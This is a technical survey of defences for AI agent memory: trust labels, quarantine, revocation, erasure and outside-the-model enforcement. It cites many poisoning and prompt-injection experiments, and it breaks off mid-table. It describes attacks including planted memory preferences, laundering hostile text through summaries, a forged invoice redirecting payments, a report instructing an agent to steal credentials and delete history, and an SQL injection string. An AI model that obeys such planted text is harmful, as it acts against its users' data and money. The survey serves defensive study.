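Xu and colleagues gave agents a safe and a risky version of 36 tools in each of two toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The agents never chose the risky version when their memory held no preference or a harmless one, but they chose it in at least 97% of trials when their memory held a malicious preference. The researchers then separated the memory stores, and the table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

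| Memory design | Toolkit | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | LangChain | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Separate stores | LangChain | 88.9% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Separate stores, rules take priority | LangChain | 8.3% | 2.8% | 63.9% |
| One store | LlamaIndex | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate stores | LlamaIndex | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Separate stores, rules take priority | LlamaIndex | 5.6% | 58.3% | 100% |

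Separate stores alone did little. The priority instruction helped a lot in some settings, but Claude's result went from 2.8% to 58.3% when the toolkit changed, and a security boundary can't vary that much. In most of the failures, the model had both the rule and the preference in its context and followed the preference anyway. The separation protected the rule from alteration, as Biba's write rule would, but did not stop the preference from influencing the plan. Preventing that influence from leading to a prohibited action requires a check outside the model on the actions it proposes.

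Summarising before storage cut the share of malicious preferences that reached memory from nearly all to about 64%, but every one that got through still worked.

The attack is hard to recognise because its wording can look harmless. "Always use this booking service" is a useful memory if it came from Alice but an attack if it came from a web page. This is a good argument for deciding whether to store a memory based on its source.

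### What each check refuses

Refusing every write would prevent poisoning, but it would also lose the benefits of memory. In Anthropic's announcement, the online retailer Rakuten credits memory with cutting its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. A write check therefore has to be judged partly by the useful memories it rejects.

**Source-based rules** refuse whole categories of sources. If the team notes exclude everything from the web, they keep out strangers' text but also miss the supplier's real change of address. This loss is predictable, and clever wording can't get around the rule as long as the harness identifies sources correctly. The size of the loss is less clear. *MemLineage*, which stops records with an external ancestor from passing as trusted unless they meet a threshold, reports no loss of usefulness, but that result comes from a deterministic test harness, and ordinary work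 has many more borderline cases. The company can reduce the loss by keeping web material in a separate store, where the planner can consult it without treating it as established.

**Content screening** can accept a harmless web fact and refuse a suspicious one, but its errors are harder to predict. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag risky questions. With a general instruction, GPT-4o caught 123 of 135 attacks on a medical agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions. With the same instruction on a shopping agent, it flagged no harmless questions but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. With a more specific instruction, it caught 131 attacks on the medical agent and none on the shopping agent.

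Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score how trustworthy each candidate memory was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 of 151 candidates the maximum score and accepted them, though 54 of those were malicious. Neither version was usable, and the perfect scores are especially worrying because a later filter based on them would have let all 54 malicious records through.

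Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with optimised instructions to ignore memory requests in outside documents. The models still saved what users directly asked them to save. But on Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, the defence cut storage of the conversational memories to 6.2%, and an attack adapted to it raised the rate to 64.6%.

**Quarantine** holds back a doubtful record instead of discarding it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from Forcepoint, a security company. Each memory would be stored with its source and a risk score. The score would rise for wording meant to shape future behaviour and for vendors new to the system. A memory that contradicts an existing one would wait for the user to confirm it. In the March example, the new bank account would probably trigger several of these checks, and Alice's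 payment would go to the old account.

Quarantine delays records, and some will be useless by the time anyone looks at them. A contradiction check also favours whichever record came first. If the false account number is stored before the real one, the system will quarantine the correction.

Under **human ratification**, the system does not accept a record until a person approves it. In *PerMIT* (2026), a memory design with formally checked rules, text from an untrusted record can become trusted only if the system displays the exact text and the user accepts it. The system then copies that text into a new trusted record and leaves the original untrusted. This ensures that the trusted record matches what the user approved, but the protection depends on that one decision, and a tired user may accept whatever appears.

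Cuadros and colleagues describe a running system in which an operator approves shared memories. Before this process was in place, three plausible false entries remained in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. By late April 2026, the shared store held 12 event records, 10 of them approved. An agent still fabricated something later, and the operator added a rule about when to abstain. The example shows that operator approval is workable on a small scale, but it wasn't compared with an automatic system. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that a human approver can become a bottleneck and bring their own biases. They keep rejected candidates open to inspection, so a useful memory refused by mistake can be recovered.

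Approving 200 proposed memories a day, at 20 seconds each, would take the project assistant's administrator more than an hour. Edits to the standing instructions, promotions to the team notes and upgrades of a trust label are much rarer, so a person could review them properly. The web reader can keep saving pages to its own store without approval.

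## What permissions a summary inherits

Human approval can cover the few records that someone promotes to a shared store by hand, but most memories reach new readers through the summariser. For example, it might include something from Alice's private notes in a team summary that Bob reads. Both stores enforce their access control lists correctly, but Bob still learns what Alice wrote in private.

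An access control list protects an object but doesn't protect copies of the information in it. Any program that may read a secret file and write to a public one can copy the secret text into the public file, whose list doesn't depend on where the text came from. In older systems, the usual cause of such leaks was a Trojan horse, a useful program that also copied its user's files to a place where an attacker could read them. The summariser can leak information in the same way during its ordinary work, without an attacker.

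### Labels that travel with the data

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the MITRE Corporation, developed rules for the Multics operating system that close this route. Each subject $s$ and object $o$ has a secrecy level, $\lambda$, and

$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } \lambda(o) \le \lambda(s)$$

$$s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } \lambda(s) \le \lambda(o)$$

An access control list could enforce the first rule. The second, called the star property, stops a program from writing to anything less secret than its own level. (Biba's integrity rules reverse both.) If Alice's notes are at level 2 and the team notes are at level 1, a summariser that can read Alice's notes must run at level 2, so it can't write to the team notes. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks all of Friday's summary, including the parts that came from records Bob can already read.

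Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave a more general account, which can follow the data as well as the program. The model has a set of security classes, a relation that defines where information may flow, and an operator $\oplus$ that combines classes. If a program computes a value from inputs in classes $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it may store the value in an object of class $b$ only if

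$$a_1 \oplus \dots \oplus a_n \le b$$

where $x \le y$ means that information may flow from $x$ to $y$. The classes form a lattice, so for any two of them there is a single least restrictive class that both may flow into, and $\oplus$ picks that class. A system can therefore label any mixture of data without asking anyone.

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) reviews Denning's axioms alongside the labels that armies and governments use. Those labels pair a level, such as "secret", with a set of topics. A document that combines two others gets the higher of their levels and the topics of both.

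A memory's label can also have two parts, an audience $A$ and a trust level $i$. Information may flow from $(A, i)$ to $(B, j)$ only if $B \subseteq A$ and $j \le i$, so readers can drop out but not join, and trust can fall but not rise. The combination rule is then

$$(A, i) \oplus (B, j) = (A \cap B,\ \min(i, j))$$

A derived memory gets the intersection of its sources' audiences and the minimum of their trust levels. If the summariser combines one of Alice's notes and a team note, both at trust level 2, with a saved web page at trust level 1, the summary gets trust level 1 and only people who can read all three sources can read it.

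| Record | Audience | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's note: "Ask for a bigger team in July" | Alice | 2 |
| Team note: "Installation budget is €40,000" | Alice, Bob | 2 |
| Web page: "A team of six costs €3,000 a day" | Everyone | 1 |
| Summary: "The budget covers a bigger team for 13 days in July" | Alice | 1 |

The summary's audience is $\{\text{Alice}\} \cap \{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}\} \cap \text{everyone} = \{\text{Alice}\}$, and its trust level is $\min(2, 2, 1) = 1$. Alice's note excludes Bob, who could otherwise read the summary, and the web page lowers the trust level from 2 to 1. The summary is therefore more restricted than any of its three sources.

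Intersection and minimum give the same result however the inputs are ordered or grouped, so a summary of summaries gets the same label as a single summary of all the original records. The harness therefore needs only the labels of the immediate sources, and repeated summarizing can't raise the trust level of a stranger's text.

### How labels tighten

The drawback is that labels only become more restrictive. Suppose Bob may read 90% of the records, and each summary draws on ten records at random. He may read a summary only if he may read all ten sources, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 50 sources, it is about 0.5%. Real records cluster by subject, so the probability would usually fall more slowly, but after enough rounds of summarising, much of the memory may be closed to everyone but one person. Trust can disappear even faster, because a single web page among the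 sources is enough to make a summary untrusted.

*ClawMMU* is even stricter about trust. It treats the model as an input with the lowest authority, because injected text can steer what the model writes. Even a summary of only Alice's own notes is therefore untrusted until she approves it. Her approval is needed because the harness has no reliable way to distinguish a faithful summary from a distorted one.

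Ordinary programs can avoid some of this. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* showed that a compiler can prove that a program's supposedly non-confidential results do not depend on confidential inputs. If a payroll program prints each salary for the payroll office and a headcount for everyone, the compiler can establish that the headcount doesn't depend on the salaries. No compiler can do this for a language model, so if a planner has read everything, all its output, even a greeting like "Good morning, Bob", must be treated as depending on everything.

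*AgentKernel* labels single entries, which only delays the problem of how to label a summary. Once two entries with different labels are in the same context, whatever the model writes next needs their combined label.

### Four outcomes for a derived memory

Liu's audience rule admits a memory only if every viewer belongs to one of the memory's authorised audiences. The rule also covers memories made from other memories. When the agent stores such a memory, the system must choose one of four outcomes.

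| Outcome | Who may read the result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | A separate item for each source audience | The sources can stay apart |
| Intersection | People in every source's original audience | The result can't be divided |
| Declassification | The existing audience, plus one added by a grant | An authenticated person releases this item |
| Suppression or quarantine | Nobody | The list of sources is incomplete, or a source was reachable only through a grant |

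Partition would fix Friday's summary. The summariser writes one version for Alice and Bob from the team notes, and another for Alice alone from her own notes. It should write them in separate contexts, since Alice's notes could otherwise influence Bob's version. This takes a model call for each audience, and it leaves out any conclusion that depends on both sets of notes, such as the conclusion that the budget covers a bigger team for 13 days.

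Intersection keeps that conclusion, but only for Alice. In Liu's design the intersection is never empty, because the agent has one owner who belongs to every audience. The project assistant has no such owner, so a summary that combines one of Alice's private notes with one of Bob's would have no permitted reader. The harness should check for this first and refuse to make the summary, to avoid paying for the model call. In Liu's small test, intersection kept the derived memory available in all eight cases and suppression in none. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows how much a system would lose by suppressing every mixed summary.

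Declassification is the deliberate release of restricted information. Alice might read the summary about July and decide that Bob should have it. Her decision must be authenticated and name that one item, and no text in memory can substitute for it. The release adds a grant for Bob but leaves the summary's original audience unchanged. If the summariser later builds a monthly summary from the weekly one, the harness uses the original audience and ignores the grant. Otherwise, Bob could keep learning from the monthly summary after Alice had withdrawn her permission. Alice therefore has to release the monthly summary separately if she wants Bob to have it.

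In the remaining cases, the system suppresses the summary. For example, Alice grants Bob access to her July note, and Bob asks the assistant to summarise his week. The assistant may show him the note, but it may not store a summary that draws on it, because only Alice's grant gave it access to the note. The system also suppresses a summary when its list of sources may be wrong. In Liu's design, ordinary code records which items a transformation used, and the model never supplies or edits a source's identifier. If the list has missing or extra sources, the system discards or quarantines the result.

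### A forged invoice in ClawMMU

Trust labels matter most when a memory leads to an action. *ClawMMU*, published in October 2026, describes how a harness could check the labels at four points. Nobody has implemented this design yet, so the following example shows only how it should work.

Each piece of memory has a label that lists its owner, scope (the tasks and sessions that may use it), origins and authority level. The lowest level is Evidence, which the model may read but not use to justify an action. The highest is Policy, for content the owner has approved. Preferences and a teammate's instruction files fall in between.

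Suppose the web reader fetches a forged invoice containing the sentence "use this bank account for all future payments". The harness labels the invoice Evidence on entry because it came from a tool call. The model can read the invoice, but its text cannot change the label.

The second check comes when the planner saves a summary of the invoice. The summary gets the lowest authority among its inputs, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy, and may be used only where all its inputs may be used. Its label lists the invoice among its origins. The bank account is still Evidence, even though the agent has restated it in its own words.

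Weeks later a search returns the summary, and the harness checks whether its label is still valid. Every record has a revocation counter, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the owner revokes or corrects the record. The invoice's counter was 0 when the summariser used it, and the summary's label contains that value. If Alice has since reported the forgery, the invoice's counter is now 1. The mismatch means the summary was based on a revoked source, so the harness discards the stored label and treats the summary as newly arrived content.

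The last check happens when the planner proposes a payment. A human-reviewed schema for the payment tool marks each argument as checked, safe to take from anywhere, or uncovered. The payee is a checked argument, so its value must trace to a record with enough authority. Here it traces to the invoice, which doesn't have enough, so the harness refuses the payment unless Alice approves it. The planner can't avoid the check by inventing an account number, because an untraceable value gets the lowest authority.

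With the counters, the harness doesn't have to find every copy of a summary in caches, search indexes and saved checkpoints, because it detects an invalid copy when something tries to use it. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring a backup from before the revocation doesn't make the summary valid again.

*ClawMMU* does not guarantee that the planner will make the right payment. The planner might still pay the wrong supplier if that supplier's account details have enough authority. The main remaining risk, according to the paper, is that a reviewer wrongly marks an argument as safe, which removes the check on it.

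Over-tightening here leads to more requests for approval. Permission granted in advance, such as permission to pay the rent every month, applies only if no untrusted content entered the context in which the planner proposed the payment. If the planner looked at a web page first, Alice has to approve the rent herself. The researchers plan to measure how often owners must approve actions.

### Estimating influence or recording origin

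The minimum rule can lower a summary's trust because of a web page that was in the context but had no effect on what the model wrote. *MemLineage* makes the labels less strict by estimating how much each record in the context influenced the new one and ignoring weak influences.

It first signs every entry with the writer's cryptographic key and adds it to a log in which a deletion leaves a marker and the original entry stays. The signatures stop an outsider from inserting entries under somebody else's name. They do not help with a hostile page that the agent has summarised, because the summary has a valid signature from the agent. The system therefore also keeps a graph of derivations. Each link from a parent $p$ to a new entry $c$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, and

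$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \mathrm{trust}(p)$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of parents, and trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. A new entry is therefore as untrusted as the least trusted parent that strongly influenced it.

The paper proves that an untrusted label persists along any chain of derivations in which every weight exceeds the threshold. The proof is a short induction, and nearly all the difficulty is in keeping the weights above the threshold. In one test, a scripted judge assigned weights that fell by 30% with each step: 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four summaries and is lost at the fifth. For chains of that length, the paper recommends a threshold of no more than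 0.10, which also lets more weak influences count.

If no parent passes the threshold, *MemLineage* treats the entry as fully trusted. An attacker who can get the judging model to score every parent low can therefore remove the label. The system makes this harder by presenting the records to the judge as quoted data. An operator can also change the default to untrusted, which causes more false alarms but is probably the better choice for payments.

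In scripted tests of three kinds of memory poisoning, signatures alone stopped one attack and the full system stopped all three. These tests are good evidence for carrying labels through summaries, but they didn't test the looser rule, because they gave every record in the context a weight of 1 and so the threshold excluded nothing. In a trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex saved a summary of an untrusted vendor document and in a later session saw only the summary. It made the sensitive tool call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*. With so few runs, the true rate with *MemLineage* could still be as high as 16%.

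*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* argues that authority shouldn't depend on a link that an attacker can break. It describes three ways to "launder" a record. The agent can paraphrase a hostile page into its own note, a trusted tool can repeat the attacker's text, or several planted records can seem to confirm one another. The paper's design, TMA-NM, sets a record's authority by the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from an untrusted record stays untrusted. A tool's output is also untrusted if any input to the call was. TMA-NM's labels persist between sessions, while CaMeL and FIDES track labels within a single session.

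The proof uses a model checker, a program that explored all 3,270 reachable states of a small abstract memory with three slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement for two independent confirmations. In those states, an untrusted record never led to a consequential action without either those confirmations or a fresh approval from the user. When the gate relied on content or on derivation links instead, the checker found a sequence that broke the rule, in which an untrusted record was written, paraphrased, and then acted on. A further check supports extending the result to memories of any size, although part of that argument is by hand.

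All of this assumes that the harness labels origins correctly. If an attacker controls the company's supplier registry, false bank details will arrive with a trusted label. In tests of this weakness, one compromised source never got an action approved, but two independent ones did 67% of the time. Two sources that shared an upstream provider also succeeded 67% of the time when the monitor counted them separately, but never when it treated them as one. TMA-NM also doesn't stop an untrusted memory from influencing an ordinary answer, so Bob could still be told the wrong delivery date.

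The two papers seem to disagree about derivation records. Across eight models, mostly from 2025, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% with a defence modelled on *MemLineage*, and never with TMA-NM. But in that imitation of *MemLineage*, the paraphrase had removed the link to the hostile page, and the defence treated a memory with no link as trusted. In *MemLineage*'s own tests the link survived, because the harness counted every retrieved record as a parent. The important choice is therefore whether the harness records everything that entered the context or lets a judge decide what mattered. Treating a missing link as untrusted reduced the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear, and attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

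### Revoking a grant and revoking a source

According to *ClawMMU*'s comparison of existing systems, *MemLineage* and TMA-NM carry labels through memory but do not revoke derived memories. In 1976, Griffiths and Wade's *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* gave a precise account of revocation in System R, an IBM research database. A table's creator has every permission on it, can grant permissions to others, and can let them pass those permissions on. The database stores the grants as a graph, with the time of each one.

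Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) explain in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* that revocation is recursive, so revoking a user's privilege also deletes every grant that depended on it and has no other support. Suppose the administrator lets Alice read a table at 9:00, Alice passes the permission to Bob at 10:00, and Bob passes it to Carol at 11:00. If the administrator then revokes Alice's permission, Bob and Carol lose theirs too. If the administrator had also given Bob the permission directly at 10:30, with the right to pass it on, he and Carol would both keep access. But if the direct grant came at noon, Bob would keep his access and Carol would lose hers, because Bob's only authority to grant her access at 11:00 came from Alice.

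This can be too much if Alice has merely changed jobs, so Bertino and colleagues add a kind of revocation that does not cascade. Still, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes System R's basic approach as essentially unchanged in later databases.

A grant survives as long as one remaining chain supports it, so Bob's second grant protects his access to the table. But a derived memory such as a summary depends on all its sources together, so revoking any of them makes it suspect. If a summary repeats the forged invoice, having a second, genuine source does not protect it, although the summariser can write a new summary from the genuine source alone.

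In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent learned new skills from earlier ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. *Always-On Agents* lists five properties that an agent's memory should preserve, one of which is that deletions spread to derived records. It observes that nothing in a typical agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in its derivatives.

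### How much a system must forget

A revocation counter stops the harness from relying on a summary's old label, but the text remains on disk. That is not enough if Alice asks the company to erase something. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe a system called LinEra that makes erasure spread through encryption. It computes the key for each derived memory $d$ from the keys of its parents:

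$$k_d = H(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, r_d)$$

$H$ is a one-way function and $r_d$ is a secret value unique to this memory. When the system destroys a source's key, nobody can compute the keys of its descendants, so the descendants become unreadable everywhere, including in old backups, and the system does not have to find them. Because of $r_d$, the system can also erase one bad summary and leave its sources intact.

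Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write memories from the conversations. They then asked the system to forget the messages that contained the secrets. An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when every record had its own unrelated key, and none with LinEra. Most of the leaks came from the model's own copies, since it had written the exact secret into a derived memory in 60 cases.

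LinEra counts everything in the writer's context as a parent, so it erases memories that the forgotten message may not have influenced. How many it erases depends on how much the writer read. The table compares two models. One summarised whole sessions with some earlier summaries in its context, and the other extracted facts from four messages ("turns") at a time. The answer score, out of 100, measures word overlap with the correct answer and covers only questions whose evidence survived.

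| | Whole-session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average source turns behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories erased when 1% of turns are forgotten | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Score after forgetting 1% and rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Score after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |

Forgetting one turn in a hundred erased nearly three-quarters of the memories built from whole sessions and halved the answer score. With four-turn windows it made little difference. The explanation is the same arithmetic that kept Bob from reading summaries with many sources. If the system forgets a random share $p$ of the turns, a memory written from $f$ turns survives with probability

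$$(1-p)^f$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $f = 3.8$, this is about 96%. The formula, applied to the actual distribution of source counts, predicted losses of 77.2% for whole sessions and 3.8% for windows, close to the measured losses.

The lost memories can be rewritten from the turns that remain. Summarising 169 whole sessions again took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. When the memories covered windows instead, 57 short summaries had to be rewritten.

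Small windows look like the better choice even for a company that never deletes anything, because they produced better answers from the start. They should also keep access labels less restrictive, since four consecutive messages usually have the same audience. But the model copied exact secrets more often from small windows (68 cases compared with 60), so adopting them without tracking derivations makes ordinary deletion slightly less effective. A writer that sees only four messages also can't record that the supplier has been late three times since March, though the planner may work this out later by retrieving three separate memories.

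Ameur and colleagues also tried a looser rule that counted only the three most similar records in the context as parents. In a smaller run with 35 secrets, it erased 56 objects, compared with 526 under the strict rule, but left the topics of three secrets readable. With the larger model and whole sessions, 13 of the 71 topics leaked. *MemLineage*'s threshold carries the same risk, since any rule that estimates influence will sometimes miss a parent that mattered.

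Existing software may be badly suited to the strict rule. Mem0, for example, shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. When LinEra erased two messages in a six-message test, only one of Mem0's 11 memories remained. In a longer test, 3 of 130 remained. Mem0's own deletion function removed only three memories, but all three secrets were still in its files afterwards.

LinEra can't erase a fact repeated in another message, a copy made before the request, or anything the model learned in training. Its erasure is also permanent. If the invoice that Alice reported as forged turns out to be genuine, she could still review and approve the summary with *ClawMMU*'s counters, whereas LinEra would have destroyed it. The project assistant should therefore use counters for sources that somebody doubts and destroy keys only for information that has to disappear.

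## Enforcing the rules when a model composes the requests

Labels and revocation counters protect memory only if something checks them each time the planner requests a read, write or other action. A payroll program can make only a short list of requests, which a programmer wrote in advance and a reviewer can read. The data it processes, such as an employee's name, can't add a new request to that list. The planner, however, composes new requests at every step, often just after reading text that a stranger wrote, and that text can influence what it requests.

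A request can pass an access check even if the user didn't want it made. Suppose Bob asks for a summary of the supplier's web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier the installation budget. If the planner follows it, Bob wanted neither the budget read nor the message sent, but both requests pass their checks because the planner is allowed to read the budget for him and to send messages to the supplier.

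*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A developer asks an agent to summarise reported problems with a program, and one report contains instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them elsewhere and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own privileges, so every step is an ordinary local action and the logs show only legitimate-looking calls. Testing before release is also less useful, because the agent's behaviour depends on text that nobody has written yet.

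### The case for a check outside the model

The argument for keeping the rules out of the model's hands has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The model reads text by people who have no right to give it orders.
2. The model can't reliably prevent such text from acting as an order.
3. Whoever writes the text can therefore influence which requests the model makes.
4. If the model also applies the access rules, the same text can influence how it applies them.
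5. A rule meant to stop someone should not depend on anything that person can influence.
6. So code that the text can't influence has to apply the rules, and it has to apply them to every request.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, defends it in *prompt injection is not sql injection*. A database distinguishes instructions from data, but a language model only predicts the next token, whether the preceding tokens were instructions or data. GateMem's results also support the premise, since models disclosed protected facts even when they had been given the policy.

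Better training helps models resist indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which many real attackers can't.

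Even a 0.5% attack success rate is high for an access rule. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can usually make more than 200. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reasonably concludes that a robust model reduces the burden on the other defences, but that security must not depend on it alone.

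Another objection is that some rules, such as "Keep Carol informed, but don't embarrass the company", need judgement that a table lookup can't provide. A person or a second model can make that judgement outside the planner, but a second model brings back part of the problem. In tests of three released command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found a model-based monitor that judged text the agent itself controlled. The second model should therefore only narrow what the code allows, as with privacy norms.

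An outside check also can't detect intent. The monitor can read a message to the supplier, but nothing in the message shows whether Bob wanted it sent. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that a policy captures what users meant is an open research problem. But code can record where each part of a request came from, which is often good evidence of intent. If Alice typed an account number, she probably wants the money to go there, but if the number came from a web page, she may never have seen it.

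The NCSC considers a model an "inherently confusable" deputy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The NCSC therefore advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

### Two lessons from databases

Databases had their own version of this problem. Suppose an application looks up Carol's notes by pasting the topic she types into a command:

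```sql
SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = 'carol' AND topic = '...'
```

If she types `x' OR owner = 'alice`, the quotation mark ends the topic early and the database receives a different command:

```sql
SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = 'carol' AND topic = 'x' OR owner = 'alice'
```

This returns all of Alice's notes. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the application sends the command with numbered blanks and supplies the values separately:

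```sql
SELECT text FROM notes WHERE owner = $1 AND topic = $2
```

The database now treats whatever Carol types only as a topic. The database engine can't interpret the input as an instruction, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains.

This remedy works well on the requests a model makes, but not on the text it reads, because a model's context has no numbered blanks. The harness can offer the planner a `search_notes(topic)` tool, keep the command in ordinary code, and fill in the owner from the signed-in session. The planner may choose a poor topic, but no topic can turn the search into a deletion or change whose notes it covers.

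The model may have to write the SQL itself for questions that don't fit a fixed form, such as which suppliers have been late more than twice since March. The harness should run the query under the requester's database role, not the service's account, which can usually read everything. If Carol's role has no permission to read Alice's notes, a query for them under that role fails regardless of who persuaded the model to write it.

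In PostgreSQL, a service account can switch to Carol's role with `SET ROLE`, but a model-written query could include `RESET ROLE` and switch back. The harness should therefore log in as Carol's role from the start. It should also check which views she can query, because a PostgreSQL view normally reads its tables with the permissions of the view's owner. When Alice shares her screen with Carol, a single person's role is too broad, so the query needs a role limited to what both may read.

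### MemClaw's two doors

A correct access rule doesn't help if a request path fails to apply it. The clearest measurements of this problem come from MemClaw, the commercial service whose fetch-by-identifier path ignored agents' trust levels. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested it in May 2026 with a program called ArgusFleet. This was not an independent audit, because the same group built MemClaw and ArgusFleet, and three of the paper's five authors work for Caura.ai, but the paper did report results unfavorable to the service.

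The researchers set up four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for the whole fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then tried to reach all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. In 164 of them, the agent had no right to the secret under the fleet and agent rules.

| Path | Credential | Out-of-scope records returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch by identifier | Customer-wide key | 164 of 164 |
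| Search | Customer-wide key, with a fleet filter | 72 of 164 |
| Fetch by identifier, after repair | Low-trust agent's own key | 0 of 36 |

The first row isn't itself a violation, although it looks like a total failure. The customer-wide key covers every record the customer has and doesn't identify an agent, so the service had no narrower permission to enforce. The result doesn't show whether the service would enforce a narrower key, but it does show why a company shouldn't give its agents the customer-wide one.

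The violation appeared when the researchers gave agents their own keys. Reading another fleet's records requires trust level 2, but an agent at level 1 could fetch them. The gateway had resolved the agent's identity and attached it to the request, which met Lampson's requirement that the system supply the requester's true name, but the fetching code didn't check that identity.

Each search request included a filter for the agent's own fleet, yet 72 of 164 searches returned a record from outside the permitted scope. Search also missed 4 of the 28 records it should have found. The key was customer-wide, so no unauthorised caller obtained records, but the results show that a search can return records its filter should exclude. Another test in the same study found no leaks in 80 searches from other fleets. This is hard to reconcile with the first result and suggests that the leak rate depends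 heavily on the records and queries.

The repair gave the fetch path the scope check that search already had. The check then blocked all 36 low-trust reads and allowed all 36 authorised ones, but with so few attempts its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.6%. A refused request now returns "not found", so it doesn't confirm that the record exists. The evidence for the original fault is weaker than for the repair, because it rests on a small test and a reading of the code that nobody can now repeat on the live service.

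In the project assistant, one database policy or shared function should serve both paths. Checks in different places also have to share their state. *PerMIT* examines an email benchmark whose policy was supposed to block outgoing messages once the agent had read untrusted text. The search tool recorded the untrusted read in one part of the program, but the sending tool checked another part, which was never updated. Four attacks on one model therefore succeeded, although the policy as written would have stopped them.

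### Any writable file can be a memory

Suppose the company fixes every path into its five stores, but the planner also has a tool for editing files. On Monday, after reading a hostile page, the planner writes a line in `todo.md`. On Thursday, another run opens the file and follows the line. The file has served as memory, but it has no access list, trust label or revocation counter. A calendar entry, a draft email or a saved session can serve as memory in the same way. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that an agent resumed a saved session and trusted a forged record in it.

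*Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor guarding a declared set of tools has complete mediation only if the agent has no other way to act, and a script that the agent writes and runs may give it one. *Kairos* puts the monitor at the boundary of the isolated environment in which the agent runs. The effects of tool calls and of the agent's own scripts both cross that boundary, so the monitor handles them as the same kind of event. It can hold back a write while the agent continues with a provisional copy.

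A monitor at that level handles files and network connections, so the company has to translate a rule about Alice's private notes into rules about those. A simpler measure is to give each run a temporary folder and erase it afterwards. This removes accidental memories, but it also removes useful working files unless the planner saves them through the guarded interface. If files must persist, the harness should give their contents the trust level of whatever the agent had read when it wrote them.

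### CaMeL

Complete mediation checks every request against the rules, but the page Bob asked about can still steer the planner towards requests that the rules allow. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It uses the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content.

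The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. If Alice asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the program might be:

```python
invoice = find_record("latest supplier invoice")
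amount = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice)
account = look_up_register("supplier")
pay(account, amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to email Alice's notes to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it can't add a fifth line to the program, but it can still return a false total. A policy on `pay` can limit the damage by requiring the amount to match a purchase order and the account to come from the company's register, much as ClawMMU checks a payment's arguments.

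In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design on recent models. They used AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks, and divided its tools among several agents under an orchestrator. They switched the policies off, so the results measure only the fixed plan. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

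| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
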